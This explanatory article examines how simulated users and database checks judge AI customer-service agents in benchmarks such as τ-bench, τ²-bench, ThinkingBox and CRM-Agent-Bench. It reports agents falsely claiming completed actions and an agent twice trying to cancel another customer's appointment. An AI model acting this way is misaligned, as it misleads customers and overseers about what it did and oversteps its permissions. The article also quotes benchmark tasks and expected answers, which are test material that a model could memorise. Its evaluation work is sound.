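# Simulated users as judges of AI agents: what they measure and what they miss

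## What is a simulated user, and how can it serve as a test oracle?

A simulated user is a program that plays the part of a person using an AI system. Developers use simulated users to test AI agents. An agent here is a system that talks with someone and acts for them through software tools, for instance by looking up an order, changing a booking or paying out a refund. Most agents run on a large language model, and today the simulated user usually does too. The simulated user has a script that sets out who the customer is, what they want and what they know. The two programs converse until one ends the exchange, and an automatic procedure then decides whether the agent succeeded.

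### A refund that a fixed test cannot assess

Suppose a customer buys a kettle and a lamp from an online shop in one order. The kettle leaks, and the customer wants it refunded to the card used for the order. The customer remembers an email address but not the order number. The shop allows a refund for a single item within 30 days of delivery, once the agent has verified the customer's identity, stated the amount and received a clear yes. The agent therefore has to ask for identification, find the order, work out which item is faulty, get consent and call the refund tool with the right item and card.

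A fixed question-and-answer test supplies an input and compares the output with a stored answer. This works for a question like "How long do I have to return a kettle?" but not for a conversation in which the customer's next message depends on the agent's last one. An agent that asks for the order number needs a different reply from one that asks for the email address, and a transcript recorded in advance contains only one of those replies. Writing out every branch soon becomes impractical, because five plausible questions at each turn produce 625 sequences over four turns.

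The agent's messages also don't reliably show what it did. An agent can write that the refund is on its way without having called the refund tool, and a test that checks only the text would pass it. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes how, for similar reasons, agent benchmarks moved from single-turn questions to conversations in which the agent must follow a policy and use tools over many turns.

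### World state, goal state and oracle

The world state is the content of the test environment at a given moment. In the refund case, it is the shop's database of orders, payments and refunds. The goal state is the final world state that the test designers marked as correct. Here, it contains one refund to the original card for the price of the kettle, with no change to the records for the lamp.

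*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that predict how textual environments change. It writes a single step as ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ), where sₜ is the current state, aₜ is the agent's action, and M returns a description of the next state. The survey distinguishes modelling the environment, such as a website or a software tool, from modelling the user, whose intentions and progress also change during the conversation. In a refund test, which involves both, ordinary program code updates the database exactly, but a language model writes the customer's next message, and nothing guarantees that a real customer with the same goal would have written it.

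In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an outcome is correct. William Howden introduced the term in 1978. In a 1981 passage reproduced on the software-testing site DevelopSense, he describes an oracle as an external mechanism for checking output, which may be a table, a value worked out by hand or an informal statement of requirements. An oracle is easy to find for a program that squares numbers, but nobody has a full statement of correct behaviour for most programs. Testers call the resulting difficulty the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues observe in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that research has made far more progress on generating test inputs than on checking outputs. A simulated user is primarily a generator of inputs, so whether it can also serve as an oracle is a separate question.

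Barr and colleagues define an oracle D as a function that accepts or rejects a sequence of inputs and observed responses. They compare it with an imaginary "ground truth" oracle G, which always gives the right answer but can't be consulted except in trivial cases. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct (D(a) ⇒ G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G(a) ⇒ D(a)). In general, no test oracle is both sound and complete.

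In the refund example, a check that requires the final database to match the goal state in every field is incomplete, because it would reject an agent that did everything right but also left a harmless note on the order. If the check requires only a refund of the right amount, it is unsound, because it would accept an agent that refunded the kettle and also cancelled the lamp.

### Source of truth, actor and judge

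A real customer does several jobs in a conversation like this one, and a simulated user takes over some or all of them. People often treat these jobs as one when they discuss simulated users, but a simulated user can fail at one job and still do the others well.

The simulated user serves as a source of truth because it holds the goal and the facts that the agent must elicit, such as which item leaks, where the money should go, and whether a gift card would do instead. The agent can't get these anywhere else. If the simulator (the model, prompt and tools that together produce the simulated user) gives a wrong email address or asks for a refund on both items, the agent may correctly do what it was asked and still miss the goal state.

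As an actor, the simulated user changes the world. In the refund case, it may only need to click a confirmation link. In technical support, the user's actions make up most of the work, because the agent often can't access the customer's phone and the customer has to change the settings.

A simulated user acting as a judge accepts, rejects or rates the agent's work, like a customer asked whether a shop solved their problem.

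A state check automatically compares the final world state with the goal state or with stated conditions. It replaces the simulator as judge, and the simulator keeps its other two jobs. The customer's wishes are then recorded in both the script and the goal state. The check uses only the goal state, while the agent learns of the wishes only through the simulator's interpretation of the script. When the script and the goal state differ, the agent fails for a mistake it did not make.

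The simulator also does some of the judging when it decides to end the conversation, because the state check runs on whatever state exists at that moment. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) explicitly asked the simulated user after each assistant reply whether the conversation should end. If a simulated customer stops when the agent says "I'll refund that now", before the agent has called the tool, the agent fails. A more suspicious customer who asks whether the money has gone through may prompt the same agent to finish the job and pass.

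A state check also cannot detect anything the database doesn't record. An agent that pays the refund without asking for consent reaches the same final state as one that asked, and so does an agent that tells the customer the wrong arrival date for the money. Some benchmarks, including τ-bench, therefore also search the agent's replies for required information. Others add a model judge, a language model that reads the transcript or the result and gives a verdict.

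A model judge fits what Barr and colleagues call a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Their definition requires the oracle to do clearly better than a coin toss, because the tester can then reach any desired level of confidence by sampling repeatedly. A model judge meets this condition on transcripts where its errors are occasional and random, but repeated sampling doesn't help on a transcript where it makes the same error every time.

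### From dialogue research to language models

Simulated users are older than the language models that now play them. From the 1990s, researchers working on spoken dialogue systems, such as automated telephone services, wanted their systems to learn what to ask and when to confirm. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes the hope that systems would discover good dialogue strategies through trial and error, which takes a great many dialogues. *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model* (Schatzmann and Young, 2009) explains that a fixed set of recorded dialogues can't train a system directly, because the system learns by exploring alternative paths through a dialogue. Recorded dialogues are inadequate for the refund test for the same reason.

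Rule-based simulators followed instructions their designers wrote by hand. Statistical simulators chose the user's next move according to probabilities, which researchers could estimate from recorded dialogues. Most of them exchanged coded moves, such as "inform: item = kettle", instead of full sentences. Schatzmann and Young's model keeps the user's pending moves on a stack called an agenda. In the refund case, the stack might hold "state the problem", "name the item" and "ask for the card refund". The simulator takes moves off the top as it makes them. When the system asks for an email address, the simulator puts "give email address" on top so that it handles that request first.

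Doubts about these simulators arose early. Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005) warned in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* that researchers trained systems on simulated users but rarely tested the learned strategies on real ones. Pietquin and Hastie (2013) concluded in *A survey on metrics for the evaluation of user simulations* that a simulation's quality strongly affects both a dialogue system's measured performance and the strategy it learns. They also found that the field had no commonly adopted way to measure that quality.

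From about 2023, language models took over the role of simulated user. They write ordinary sentences and don't need a collection of dialogues from the shop in question. A developer can create a new customer by describing one in a paragraph. But the older doubts about simulated users remained. In 2025, Wang and colleagues still described controlled comparisons between simulated and human users as scarce, and Seshadri and colleagues have since found that agents' success rates with the two can differ considerably.

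### Why simulated users replaced people

The main reasons for simulating users are cost and speed. Pietquin and Hastie say simulation became a research field because collecting and annotating real dialogues is expensive and slow, and Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2020), in *Survey on evaluation methods for dialogue systems*, make the same complaint about evaluation by people. Wang and colleagues collected 2,124 human conversations from 146 participants, who spent an average of two to three hours each, or about 300 to 440 hours in total. Seshadri and colleagues allowed each participant 35 to 40 minutes to complete four customer-service tasks. At that pace, people would need 73 to 83 hours to run 100 tasks five times each, and the same again for every new version of the agent, whereas simulated conversations can run in parallel overnight.

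Wang and colleagues also mention privacy, since a developer who simulates customers needs less data from real ones. They add that simulation can help developers avoid expensive A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of a system on live customers.

Simulated users also make tests easier to repeat, within limits. A tester can restore the database, load the same script and present the leaking kettle to every agent under the same conditions, whereas a person who has done the task once already knows what the agent will ask. But language models usually vary their wording from run to run, so the tester can repeat the set-up but not the exact conversation. Repeating the set-up also requires the same model to remain available. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Sonnet 3.5, one of the models in the original τ-bench paper, but could not because its developer had retired it in October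 2025.

### From a test score to a decision

A shop that tests its agent on simulated refunds wants to know how the agent will handle real ones. Medical schools have a similar aim when they examine students on mannequins or on actors who play patients. In *Validation of educational assessments*, Cook and Hatala (2016) note that educators usually want to know how a student would do in real life, and rarely how well the student does in a simulation. Whether a test can show this is a question of validity, which is how far the evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a test score. Cook and Hatala describe a framework by Michael Kane, a theorist of educational measurement, that divides the reasoning from a test performance to a decision into four inferences.

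*Scoring* is the inference from the agent's performance to its score. If an agent handles the kettle conversation and the test records a pass, the inference holds when the pass reflects what mattered in the conversation. It fails if the agent never asked for consent and the state check couldn't detect that, or if the agent did well but the simulator gave it the wrong address.

*Generalization* is the inference from the score to similar tasks. Suppose the agent passes 40 of 50 refund tasks. The shop would like to infer that, with the same simulator, the agent would pass about 80% of all the refund tasks that might have been written. Whether this inference is sound depends on how the tasks were chosen (for example, whether they include gifts, expired cards and late returns) and how many there are. Even if the 50 were a random sample, the 95% margin of error would be about 11 percentage points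 either way.

*Extrapolation* is the step from the test to the real setting. Real customers misremember when they bought the kettle, answer a different question from the one the agent asked, or leave halfway through. Fidelity, meaning how closely the simulated user matches real users in a stated respect, matters most at this step. Increasing the test to five thousand simulated conversations would shrink the margin of error to about one point, but it would not narrow the gap between simulated and real customers.

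The *decision* inference leads from expected real performance to an action, such as releasing the agent. An 80% success rate with real customers might justify release if the agent passes the remaining 20% of cases to staff, but it would not if the agent sometimes pays refunds to strangers.

Cook and Hatala stress that plentiful evidence for one inference cannot make up for a lack of evidence for another. They advise writing down the assumptions behind the intended use before gathering evidence, and testing the most doubtful ones first. With simulated users, the most doubtful assumption will often be extrapolation, which is also expensive to test because it requires bringing back the people the simulator replaced. Strictly speaking, the evidence also holds only for the purpose, setting and group for which it was collected. A shop that compares its simulated customers with real kettle buyers,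 for example, learns little about simulating an airline's passengers.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI evaluation in *Measurement to Meaning*. They start with the claim and ask what evidence it needs. On this point they quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Their main distinction is between a criterion, which is directly measurable, and a construct, which is abstract and measurable only through indirect signs.

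"This agent passes 80% of refund tasks with this simulator" is a claim about a criterion that the test measures directly. The main concerns are whether the tasks cover the range of refund requests and whether the result holds in other conditions. "This agent will give 80% of our customers the right refund" is a claim about a different criterion, and it needs evidence that the pass rate with the simulator predicts the rate with real customers. "This agent is good at using tools" is a claim about a construct. It needs evidence that the score correlates with other measures of the same ability and doesn't just track an unrelated one. Salaudeen and colleagues describe a developer making this last kind of claim, using τ-bench as a proxy for agents' tool use.

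Predictive evidence is unavailable for some claims about AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies Salaudeen and colleagues' framework but leaves out criterion validity, the agreement of a test with an accepted standard, because no such standard exists for the properties it examines. A shop, however, can compare what its simulated tests predicted with what happened to the real customers who ask for refunds every day.

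## How do a scripted user and a database produce a verdict?

Several current tests of customer-service agents build on τ-bench, the Tool-Agent-User Interaction Benchmark. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed letting an agent talk to a simulated customer and then inspecting the business's database. They describe two artificial businesses in the conference version of the paper (2025). They wrote 115 tasks for an online shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and 50 tasks for an airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations.

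### The course of a run

Every run of a task starts from the same database, which neither the agent nor the simulated user can see directly. The agent reads and changes it through tools, such as one that looks up an order and one that returns delivered items. Each tool is an ordinary Python function, so the same call on the same database always has the same effect. The simulated user can only talk, although some later tests give it tools.

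The agent also receives a policy document. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode, even when the customer supplies a user ID. Before changing any record, the agent must list the details of the change and get an explicit yes. The tools enforce some of the rules. For example, the tool returns an error if the agent tries to use a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent must apply other rules itself. The airline's policy sets the number of free bags by membership tier and cabin, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

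The simulated user works from a script that the agent never sees, and opens the conversation with a request. In the original experiments, GPT-4 played the user. For each new message, it received the script and the conversation so far, but not the agent's tool calls, so its only information about a refund, for example, came from the agent's messages. The run ends when the simulated user writes a stop marker or the agent has taken 30 actions, counting both messages and tool calls. A program then compares the final database with the goal state.

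### Mei Davis and the water bottle

In one of the shop's tasks, the simulated user plays Mei Davis, whose postcode is 80217. She wants to return a water bottle, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions available. The simulator must mention both requests together. If only one is possible, Mei prefers the one that saves her more money, but she wants to know what she would save either way. She is also in debt and sad, and keeps her messages very brief.

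She can have only one, because the shop lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. A return changes the order's status from "delivered" to "return requested", and the exchange tool rejects any order whose status isn't "delivered".

The agent therefore has to identify Mei, find her order, look up the available versions of the bed and the chair, and work out both savings. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange would save $41.64, so Mei should choose the return. The goal state is the starting database plus one change, a return of the bottle with the refund going to Mei's credit card. The agent can look up records in any order, since lookups don't change the database.

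Yao and colleagues calculate the reward for a run as

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal state, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Otherwise each factor is 0. In Mei's task, the information check searches the messages for the character strings "54.04" and "41.64". Because the reward is a product, a correct database can't make up for a missing amount, or the reverse.

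| What the agent does | State check | Information check | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| States both amounts, gets a yes, returns the bottle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns the bottle but states only $54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| States both amounts and says it has returned the bottle, but never calls the tool | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| States both amounts and returns the bottle without waiting for a yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An error in the conversation can also make the database wrong. If the agent miscalculates the exchange saving as $61.64, the simulated user will probably ask for the exchange, and the run fails both checks. Yao and colleagues describe failures of this kind, in which a wrong price leads the customer to request something else. The information check is also crude, since an agent fails it by rounding the exchange saving to $42 but passes if it writes both figures, whatever it claims they refer to.

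### The assumption of a single correct outcome

Comparing the database with one goal state is fair only if the script and the policy together allow just one correct outcome. If a task has a second, unrecorded correct final state, the check will wrongly fail any agent that reaches it.

A single correct outcome is hard to guarantee because the simulated user improvises wherever the script gives no instruction. Yao and colleagues describe a script that doesn't specify a preferred payment method. The simulated user may choose a credit card in one run and something else in the next, and the two databases will differ even if the agent made no mistake. Mei's script doesn't mention a card either. The policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, so her task has a single correct outcome only if her profile contains no gift card.

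Yao and colleagues looked for such gaps by testing each script with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo. They read the conversation, reworded the script and ran it again until they were certain that no ambiguity remained. They ran each of the shop's tasks more than 40 times with this agent and examined every task that it rarely or never passed. The runs also helped them write the goal states, since editing an agent's actions was easier than writing the correct ones from scratch.

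This procedure is better at finding tasks that reject correct work than tasks that accept bad work, because the former have low success rates, which attract attention, while the latter look easy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias from tuning all the scripts with the same agent. When they read 40 failed shop conversations by another model, GPT-4o, they attributed four of the failures to typos or ambiguities in the scripts, which they then corrected.

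The assumption also limits what a test can cover. If a shop's staff could reasonably settle a complaint with either a refund or a voucher, the complaint has two right answers and can't become a task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents ThinkingBox, a newer test of the same general kind developed at Microsoft. ThinkingBox excludes workflows with several defensible resolutions, so its scores don't measure how agents handle requests that call for discretion.

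### What a pass can miss

Yao and colleagues caution that a reward of 1 may be necessary for a successful conversation but isn't sufficient. Their example is an agent that issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the database doesn't show, as with the kettle refund. An agent that read out another customer's address would also pass if it got the return right and stated both amounts. Whether a pass is even necessary depends on the single-outcome assumption.

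In the same paper, Yao and colleagues ran the tasks again without the policy document in the agent's instructions. GPT-4o's success rate on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, which suggests that it had solved most of them by common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules on baggage and cancellation are harder to guess, its rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Passing an airline task is therefore much better evidence than passing a shop task that an agent has followed written rules.

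### Repeated success: pass^k

A single pass doesn't show that the agent would pass again, so Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. Its counterpart from code generation research, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run automatic tests on ten attempts and keep one that works, but a customer who asks for a refund gets only one attempt from the agent.

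Suppose an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times. The estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The benchmark's score is the average of this fraction over all tasks.

If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 trials, the estimated chance that all k trials succeed is 6/8, or 75%, for k = 1. For k = 4, it is 15/70, or about 21%, because 15 of the 70 ways to choose four trials out of eight contain only successes. The estimate of pass@4, the chance of at least one success in four trials, is 100%, because with only two failures any four trials include a success.

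Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power is simpler but gives too high a figure on average. For an observed rate of 75%, it gives about 32%. The fraction above avoids this bias. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all four attempts in any given set succeed with probability p⁴, so the share of all-successful sets equals p⁴ on average.

The choice of formula can change published results considerably. In ThinkingBox, every model attempts each of 507 tasks 20 times, and GPT-5.4 passed 128 tasks in all 20 runs. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* reports a pass^20 of 25.25%, which is 128 divided by 507. Li and colleagues use the simpler method and give 30.62% for the same model. They prefer this method because the unbiased estimate is zero for any task with fewer than k successes, so it hardly distinguishes between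 models on difficult tasks. The number of tasks a model passed in every run does not depend on the formula.

| Model | Average success rate | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks failed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but the number of tasks passed in all 20 runs was more than three times higher for Astra. On three quarters of the tasks, Astra either passed every run or failed every run, whereas Kimi-K3 passed most tasks on some runs and failed them on others. A shop could plan for Astra's failures more easily, because staff could handle the kinds of request that Astra always fails.

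In the original τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single attempt and under 25% in all eight attempts. Those scores are now only of historical interest, but the ThinkingBox results show the same drop from occasional to repeated success in much newer models.

### Variation from the simulated user

All runs of a task share the same script and starting database, so differences between runs come from the two language models. In τ-bench's main experiments, the agent's model ran at temperature 0, where a model nearly always picks the most likely next word. The simulated user ran at temperature 1, which lets the wording vary. Much of the variation in pass^k results therefore probably came from how the simulated customer phrased things. ThinkingBox instead runs most agents at temperature 1 and the simulated user at 0.3. A pass^k score applies to an agent paired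 with a particular simulator and its settings, so a shop can't treat it as a measure of how reliable the agent would be with the shop's own customers.

Some of the variation comes from mistakes by the simulated user. Yao and colleagues compared four ways of prompting the simulator, read 50 failed airline conversations for each, and attributed 2% to 4% of the failures to the simulated user.

Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, tested how verdicts change when a different model plays the user. Their benchmark, developed at the software company Salesforce, contains 555 tasks in nine areas of business, including retail, travel and payments. They ran six agents on every task three times with GPT-6 Luna as the simulated user and three times with Claude Haiku 5.5. Between 6.6% and 13.5% of individual verdicts changed, depending on the agent, but no agent's average success rate changed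 by more than two percentage points, because passes that became failures roughly balanced failures that became passes. Verdicts also differed between repeated runs with the same simulator in 4.9% to 9.6% of cases, so ordinary variation accounts for much of the change, and the new simulator appears to add a little more. Both simulators were language models with the same instructions, so the results don't show how either compares with a person.

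The simulated user's mistakes may also depend on the agent. Li and colleagues had two model judges check 19,390 replies by ThinkingBox's simulated user for contradictions and for consequential claims that neither the script nor the conversation supported. The judges flagged 6.3% of replies overall, but only 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B and 23.9% in conversations with GPT-5.2, although the simulator was the same. Two human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of the flags, so the true rates are probably lower, and nobody has checked the rates for individual agents. Still, a difference this large suggests that some agents ask questions that lead the simulator to invent answers. An agent's score would then depend partly on how well its questions suit the simulator.

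In the same audit, Li and colleagues sampled 15,000 conversations and found that in 5,843 of them the simulated user never replied after its opening request. That request is fixed text, so any variation in those runs had to come from the agent.

### Checks on outcomes, paths and side effects

τ-bench's state check ignores the path by which an agent reached the final state. ToolSandbox, which Jiarui Lu and colleagues published in 2025, also evaluates what happens along the way. Banerjee and colleagues describe how its tasks specify milestones, which are events that should happen, some of them in a set order, and "minefields", which are events that must not happen. The score reflects how closely a run matches the milestones, so an agent can earn partial credit, but it earns nothing if it triggers a forbidden event. For the leaking kettle, the milestones might include verifying the customer's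 identity before paying the refund, and a refund for the lamp would be a forbidden event.

AppWorld, by Harsh Trivedi and colleagues (2024), focuses on unwanted side effects. It gives an agent a single instruction to carry out in simulated apps, with no simulated user to answer questions. Its tests specify which data changes a task requires and which it allows, and the agent fails if it makes any other change. In the kettle example, a test could require the refund, allow a note on the order, and fail an agent that cancelled the lamp. This approach is more permissive than an exact match and still catches damage to unrelated records, but whoever writes the test has to anticipate every harmless change.

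ThinkingBox keeps the exact match. Its 507 tasks come from five fictional organisations, including a hotel company and a car insurer. In one task, a guest wants a quiet room away from the lifts and ice machines. To pass, the agent must add the request to the booking's empty list of special requests and close the open support ticket with the correct resolution. The agent fails if it tells the guest it has added the request but leaves the list empty. Microsoft argues against prescribing the sequence of tool calls, because a competent agent might open the ticket first, skip an unnecessary lookup or retry one that failed.

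Li and colleagues estimated how many failures a weaker check would miss. Of 79,853 failed runs by 12 models, 85% ended with a normal closing message. In 67%, the agent had also called a tool that changes records and had received no explicit error from its last tool call. A reviewer who looked only for these signs of completion would have counted those runs as successes. The comparison with the goal state revealed unintended extra changes in 43% of the failed runs and missing changes in 25%. These percentages depend on ThinkingBox's own verdicts being correct, but they show that an agent's closing message is poor evidence of what it has done.

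ThinkingBox is less strict about what the agent tells the customer. In 477 of the 507 tasks, nothing checks the agent's messages, so an agent could make the right change, misreport it and still pass. In the Mei Davis case, neither amount would have affected the verdict. The other 30 tasks use a model judge for narrow questions, such as whether the reply says a quiet room is subject to availability.

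The designers also gave the simulated user less freedom than it has in τ-bench. They fixed its opening request and instructed it to give other facts only when the agent asks and to copy names, dates and numbers exactly. The agent ends the conversation, so the simulated user can't cut it short. Li and colleagues point out that this user never deliberately misremembers a detail, changes its mind or stops cooperating.

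CRM-Agent-Bench checks both the agent's actions and their outcome. Each task can include up to six kinds of check: the tools the agent called, the arguments it used, the order of the calls, the final state, the content of its replies and anything it was forbidden to do. Each check scores 0 or 1, and the scores are again multiplied, so the agent must pass every check the task declares. A model judge assesses only the replies, and ordinary code runs the other checks.

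A check on attempts can catch violations that a database comparison can't. In one run, GPT-5.5 tried twice to cancel another customer's appointment, and the system refused both times. The database didn't change and the model judge accepted the agent's reply, but the agent failed because the task prohibited the attempt. In another run, only the database comparison caught the error. The agent processed the same $15.50 checkout twice and passed the checks on its reply, its tool calls and their order, but it failed because the customer's loyalty balance had risen to 310 points instead of 155.

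This design can miss errors because it checks only what the task writers thought to list. Only 200 of the 555 tasks check the database at all, and those checks cover only selected fields. When Banerjee and colleagues added an unrelated $1 transfer between two accounts to an otherwise correct checkout, the run still passed the programmed checks. They also had an auditor judge 16 deliberately chosen runs without seeing the results of those checks. The auditor rejected two runs that the checks had accepted and agreed with the checks on the other 14. One of the two was the run with the $1 transfer, which an exact match of the whole database would have caught.

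Sixteen systems scored between 64.3% and 83.6% in the first round of CRM-Agent-Bench. The leader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 85.5% over three rounds and passed 78.2% of the tasks in all three. On the 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, agents across the sixteen systems respected the prohibitions in 91.2% of runs but passed every check in only 66.8%, so most failures on these tasks came from not completing the permitted work. A high compliance rate on its own is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that does nothing also breaks no prohibition.

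Other recent work still uses exact matching. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) introduces *UI-TAU Bench*, a benchmark for agents that build a form for the user to fill in. A run counts as successful only if it produces exactly the reference database state.

Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. Claude Opus 5 averages 66.5% on ThinkingBox and 83.3% over three rounds of CRM-Agent-Bench, but the two tests differ in their tasks, simulated users and checks. The 17-point gap could come from any of these differences. A shop also couldn't tell from either score how often the model would refund the correct item.

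## What changes when the simulated user can see and alter the world?

The simulated customers in τ-bench can only talk, but a customer with a faulty phone has to carry out the repair while the agent gives instructions. *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends τ-bench to such cases. In its telecom tests, the simulated user operates a mock phone, a small program with settings and a status bar. The agent can neither see nor operate this phone.

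### Two players and two databases

Barres and colleagues model the test as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent and the user act on a shared world and each sees only part of it. The agent's database holds the phone company's records of customers, lines and plans, and the user's holds the state of the phone. A history records every message and action.

Only one player acts at a time, by calling one of its own tools or sending a message. Only the player who makes a tool call sees its result. The agent has 13 tools, and the user has 30, half to read the phone's state and half to change it. The two databases are partly connected. For example, if the agent enables roaming on the account, a phone abroad can connect. But the agent's database doesn't show whether the phone is in airplane mode.

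To keep the simulator from doing the agent's job, its instructions let it use a tool only when the agent has asked for that action. It must perform one action at a time and base its reports on what the tool returned. The facts about the phone therefore come from program code, whereas the simulated user in τ-bench has only its script. The simulator can still misreport what it sees, although annotators found fewer mistakes in the telecom conversations than in the shop and airline ones.

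### One repair from fault to verdict

In one task, the simulated user plays John Smith, whose phone has shown "No Service" for the past few hours. Before the conversation starts, the test program switches on airplane mode and dislodges the SIM card. John's script doesn't include either fault. It includes his name and phone number, along with instructions to express mild frustration if the first attempt fails and to consider the problem solved when the status bar shows a signal.

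In a sample run, the agent finds John's account and asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he sees any signal bars. John, the simulated user, checks the network status. The result shows that airplane mode is on, there is no signal and the SIM card is invalid, but he reports only the first two facts, which the agent asked about. He turns airplane mode off at the agent's request and reports that there is still no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card, learns that the phone doesn't recognise it, and tells John to take it out and put it back. The signal returns and John ends the conversation. The test program then checks only that the phone's service status is "connected".

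| Point in the repair | Airplane mode | SIM card | Service | Final condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | On | Not recognised | None | Not met |
| After John turns airplane mode off | Off | Not recognised | None | Not met |
| After John reseats the SIM card | Off | Recognised | Connected | Met |

The first status check contained the clue to the second fault, but the agent didn't learn of it until two requests later. A real customer might also have overlooked that line or not understood it, or might have read out the whole screen and shortened the repair.

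### Assembling tasks that have a solution

Barres and colleagues built the telecom tasks from small subtasks, each with one fault and three sets of functions. Initialization functions create the fault, for example by switching on airplane mode. Solution functions are the tool calls that repair it, which must be available to the agent or the user. Assertion functions specify what must be true at the end.

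The researchers grouped faults that exclude each other or are alternatives. A program then builds each task by taking at most one fault from each of 15 groups and combining the faults' functions. This produced 2,285 tasks, from which the researchers selected 114 with two to nine faults each.

Because every part of a task is code, a program can check whether the task can be solved. The program creates the faults, runs the solution functions and confirms that all the assertions hold. It also confirms that the problem persists until the last solution function has run, so no step in the recorded solution is unnecessary. In τ-bench, people had to find unsolvable tasks by reading conversations.

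However, the solvability check involves no conversation, so it shows that a repair exists but not that an agent could work it out from the policy or that a customer could follow the instructions. The assertions are also the only criterion in the telecom tests, so an agent that restored John's signal but also enabled roaming on another of his lines would pass.

### What happens without the user

An agent that fails John's task may have misdiagnosed the phone's problem, or it may have known what to do and failed to get John to do it. To separate these causes, Barres and colleagues also ran the tests without a user. The agent received a ticket describing the problem and could operate the phone directly. In John's case, it read the network status, turned off airplane mode, checked the SIM card and reseated it.

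GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks when it had to guide a user, and its success rate was 18 points higher when it controlled every tool. For o4-mini, the difference was 25 points. Both models date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence of how well current agents guide people, but the same comparison would work with any agent.

The faults, the policy and the available actions are the same in both settings, so the difference in results isolates the effect of working through another party. The agent has to ask the right questions, give instructions the user can carry out, and draw conclusions from incomplete reports. The difference also includes the effect of any mistakes the simulated user makes, so it doesn't measure the agent alone. Some of it may also come from front-loading, which means giving an agent information early that real users reveal later or only when asked. Here,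 the ticket tells the agent at the start who the customer is and what will count as a solution. This probably matters little in John's task, since he gives most of the same facts in his first two messages.

In a third setting, the agent received the complete list of correct tool calls but still had to get the user to carry out his share. This helped both models, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1, so diagnosing the problem was also difficult. Working alone raised success by 30 to 40 points on short repairs but by less than 20 points on long ones, because agents failed more often on those even without a user.

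The simulated user's personality also affected how well agents did. In some tasks, the user was a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with phones, and in others a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. When the script described no personality, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse, so leaving the personality blank doesn't necessarily simulate an average customer. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't explicitly model the gap in understanding between an expert and a novice.

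### Limits on what the user knows

A simulated phone owner can see the phone, as a real owner would, but other simulated users have wider access. *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for building simulated users, can give them web search, a memory of their own preferences, and mock versions of a company's interfaces. The more a simulated user can look up, the more its designers have to decide what a real user in that position would know.

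*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) sets this limit explicitly. It adapts AppWorld, whose tasks need no conversation, by adding gaps that only the user can fill. In one task, the agent must email a friend the user's note about workouts, but the user has two such notes. In others, the request is impossible as stated, or the user wants to approve a step before the agent takes it. The benchmark has 516 tasks, 210 of which combine two or three of these difficulties.

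For each task, the researchers wrote down the missing information as question-and-answer pairs. When the agent asks something, the simulator first decides whether the question matches one of the pairs. If it does, the simulator gives the stored answer in natural wording. Otherwise, it deflects, for instance by telling the agent to decide for itself. As in τ²-bench, a program confirms that each task is solvable. Here it runs a reference solution with the stored answers in place of the simulator's replies.

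Chen and colleagues measured how much the user's knowledge matters by giving an agent based on GPT-5.5 different access to it:

| Access to the user's knowledge | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The user refuses to provide any information | 12.8% |
| The agent has to ask | 41.8% |
| The agent has all the answers from the start | 78.1% |

The middle figure counts only runs in which the agent also asked every required question. This probably makes little difference, because agents that completed a task had nearly always asked those questions. The gap between 41.8% and 78.1% shows how much a simulator could inflate a score by giving the stored answers in its first message, since the agent would get credit without asking for them. Even with a silent user, the agent completed 24.5% of the tasks that lacked a detail. An agent choosing between two notes, for example, will sometimes guess right.

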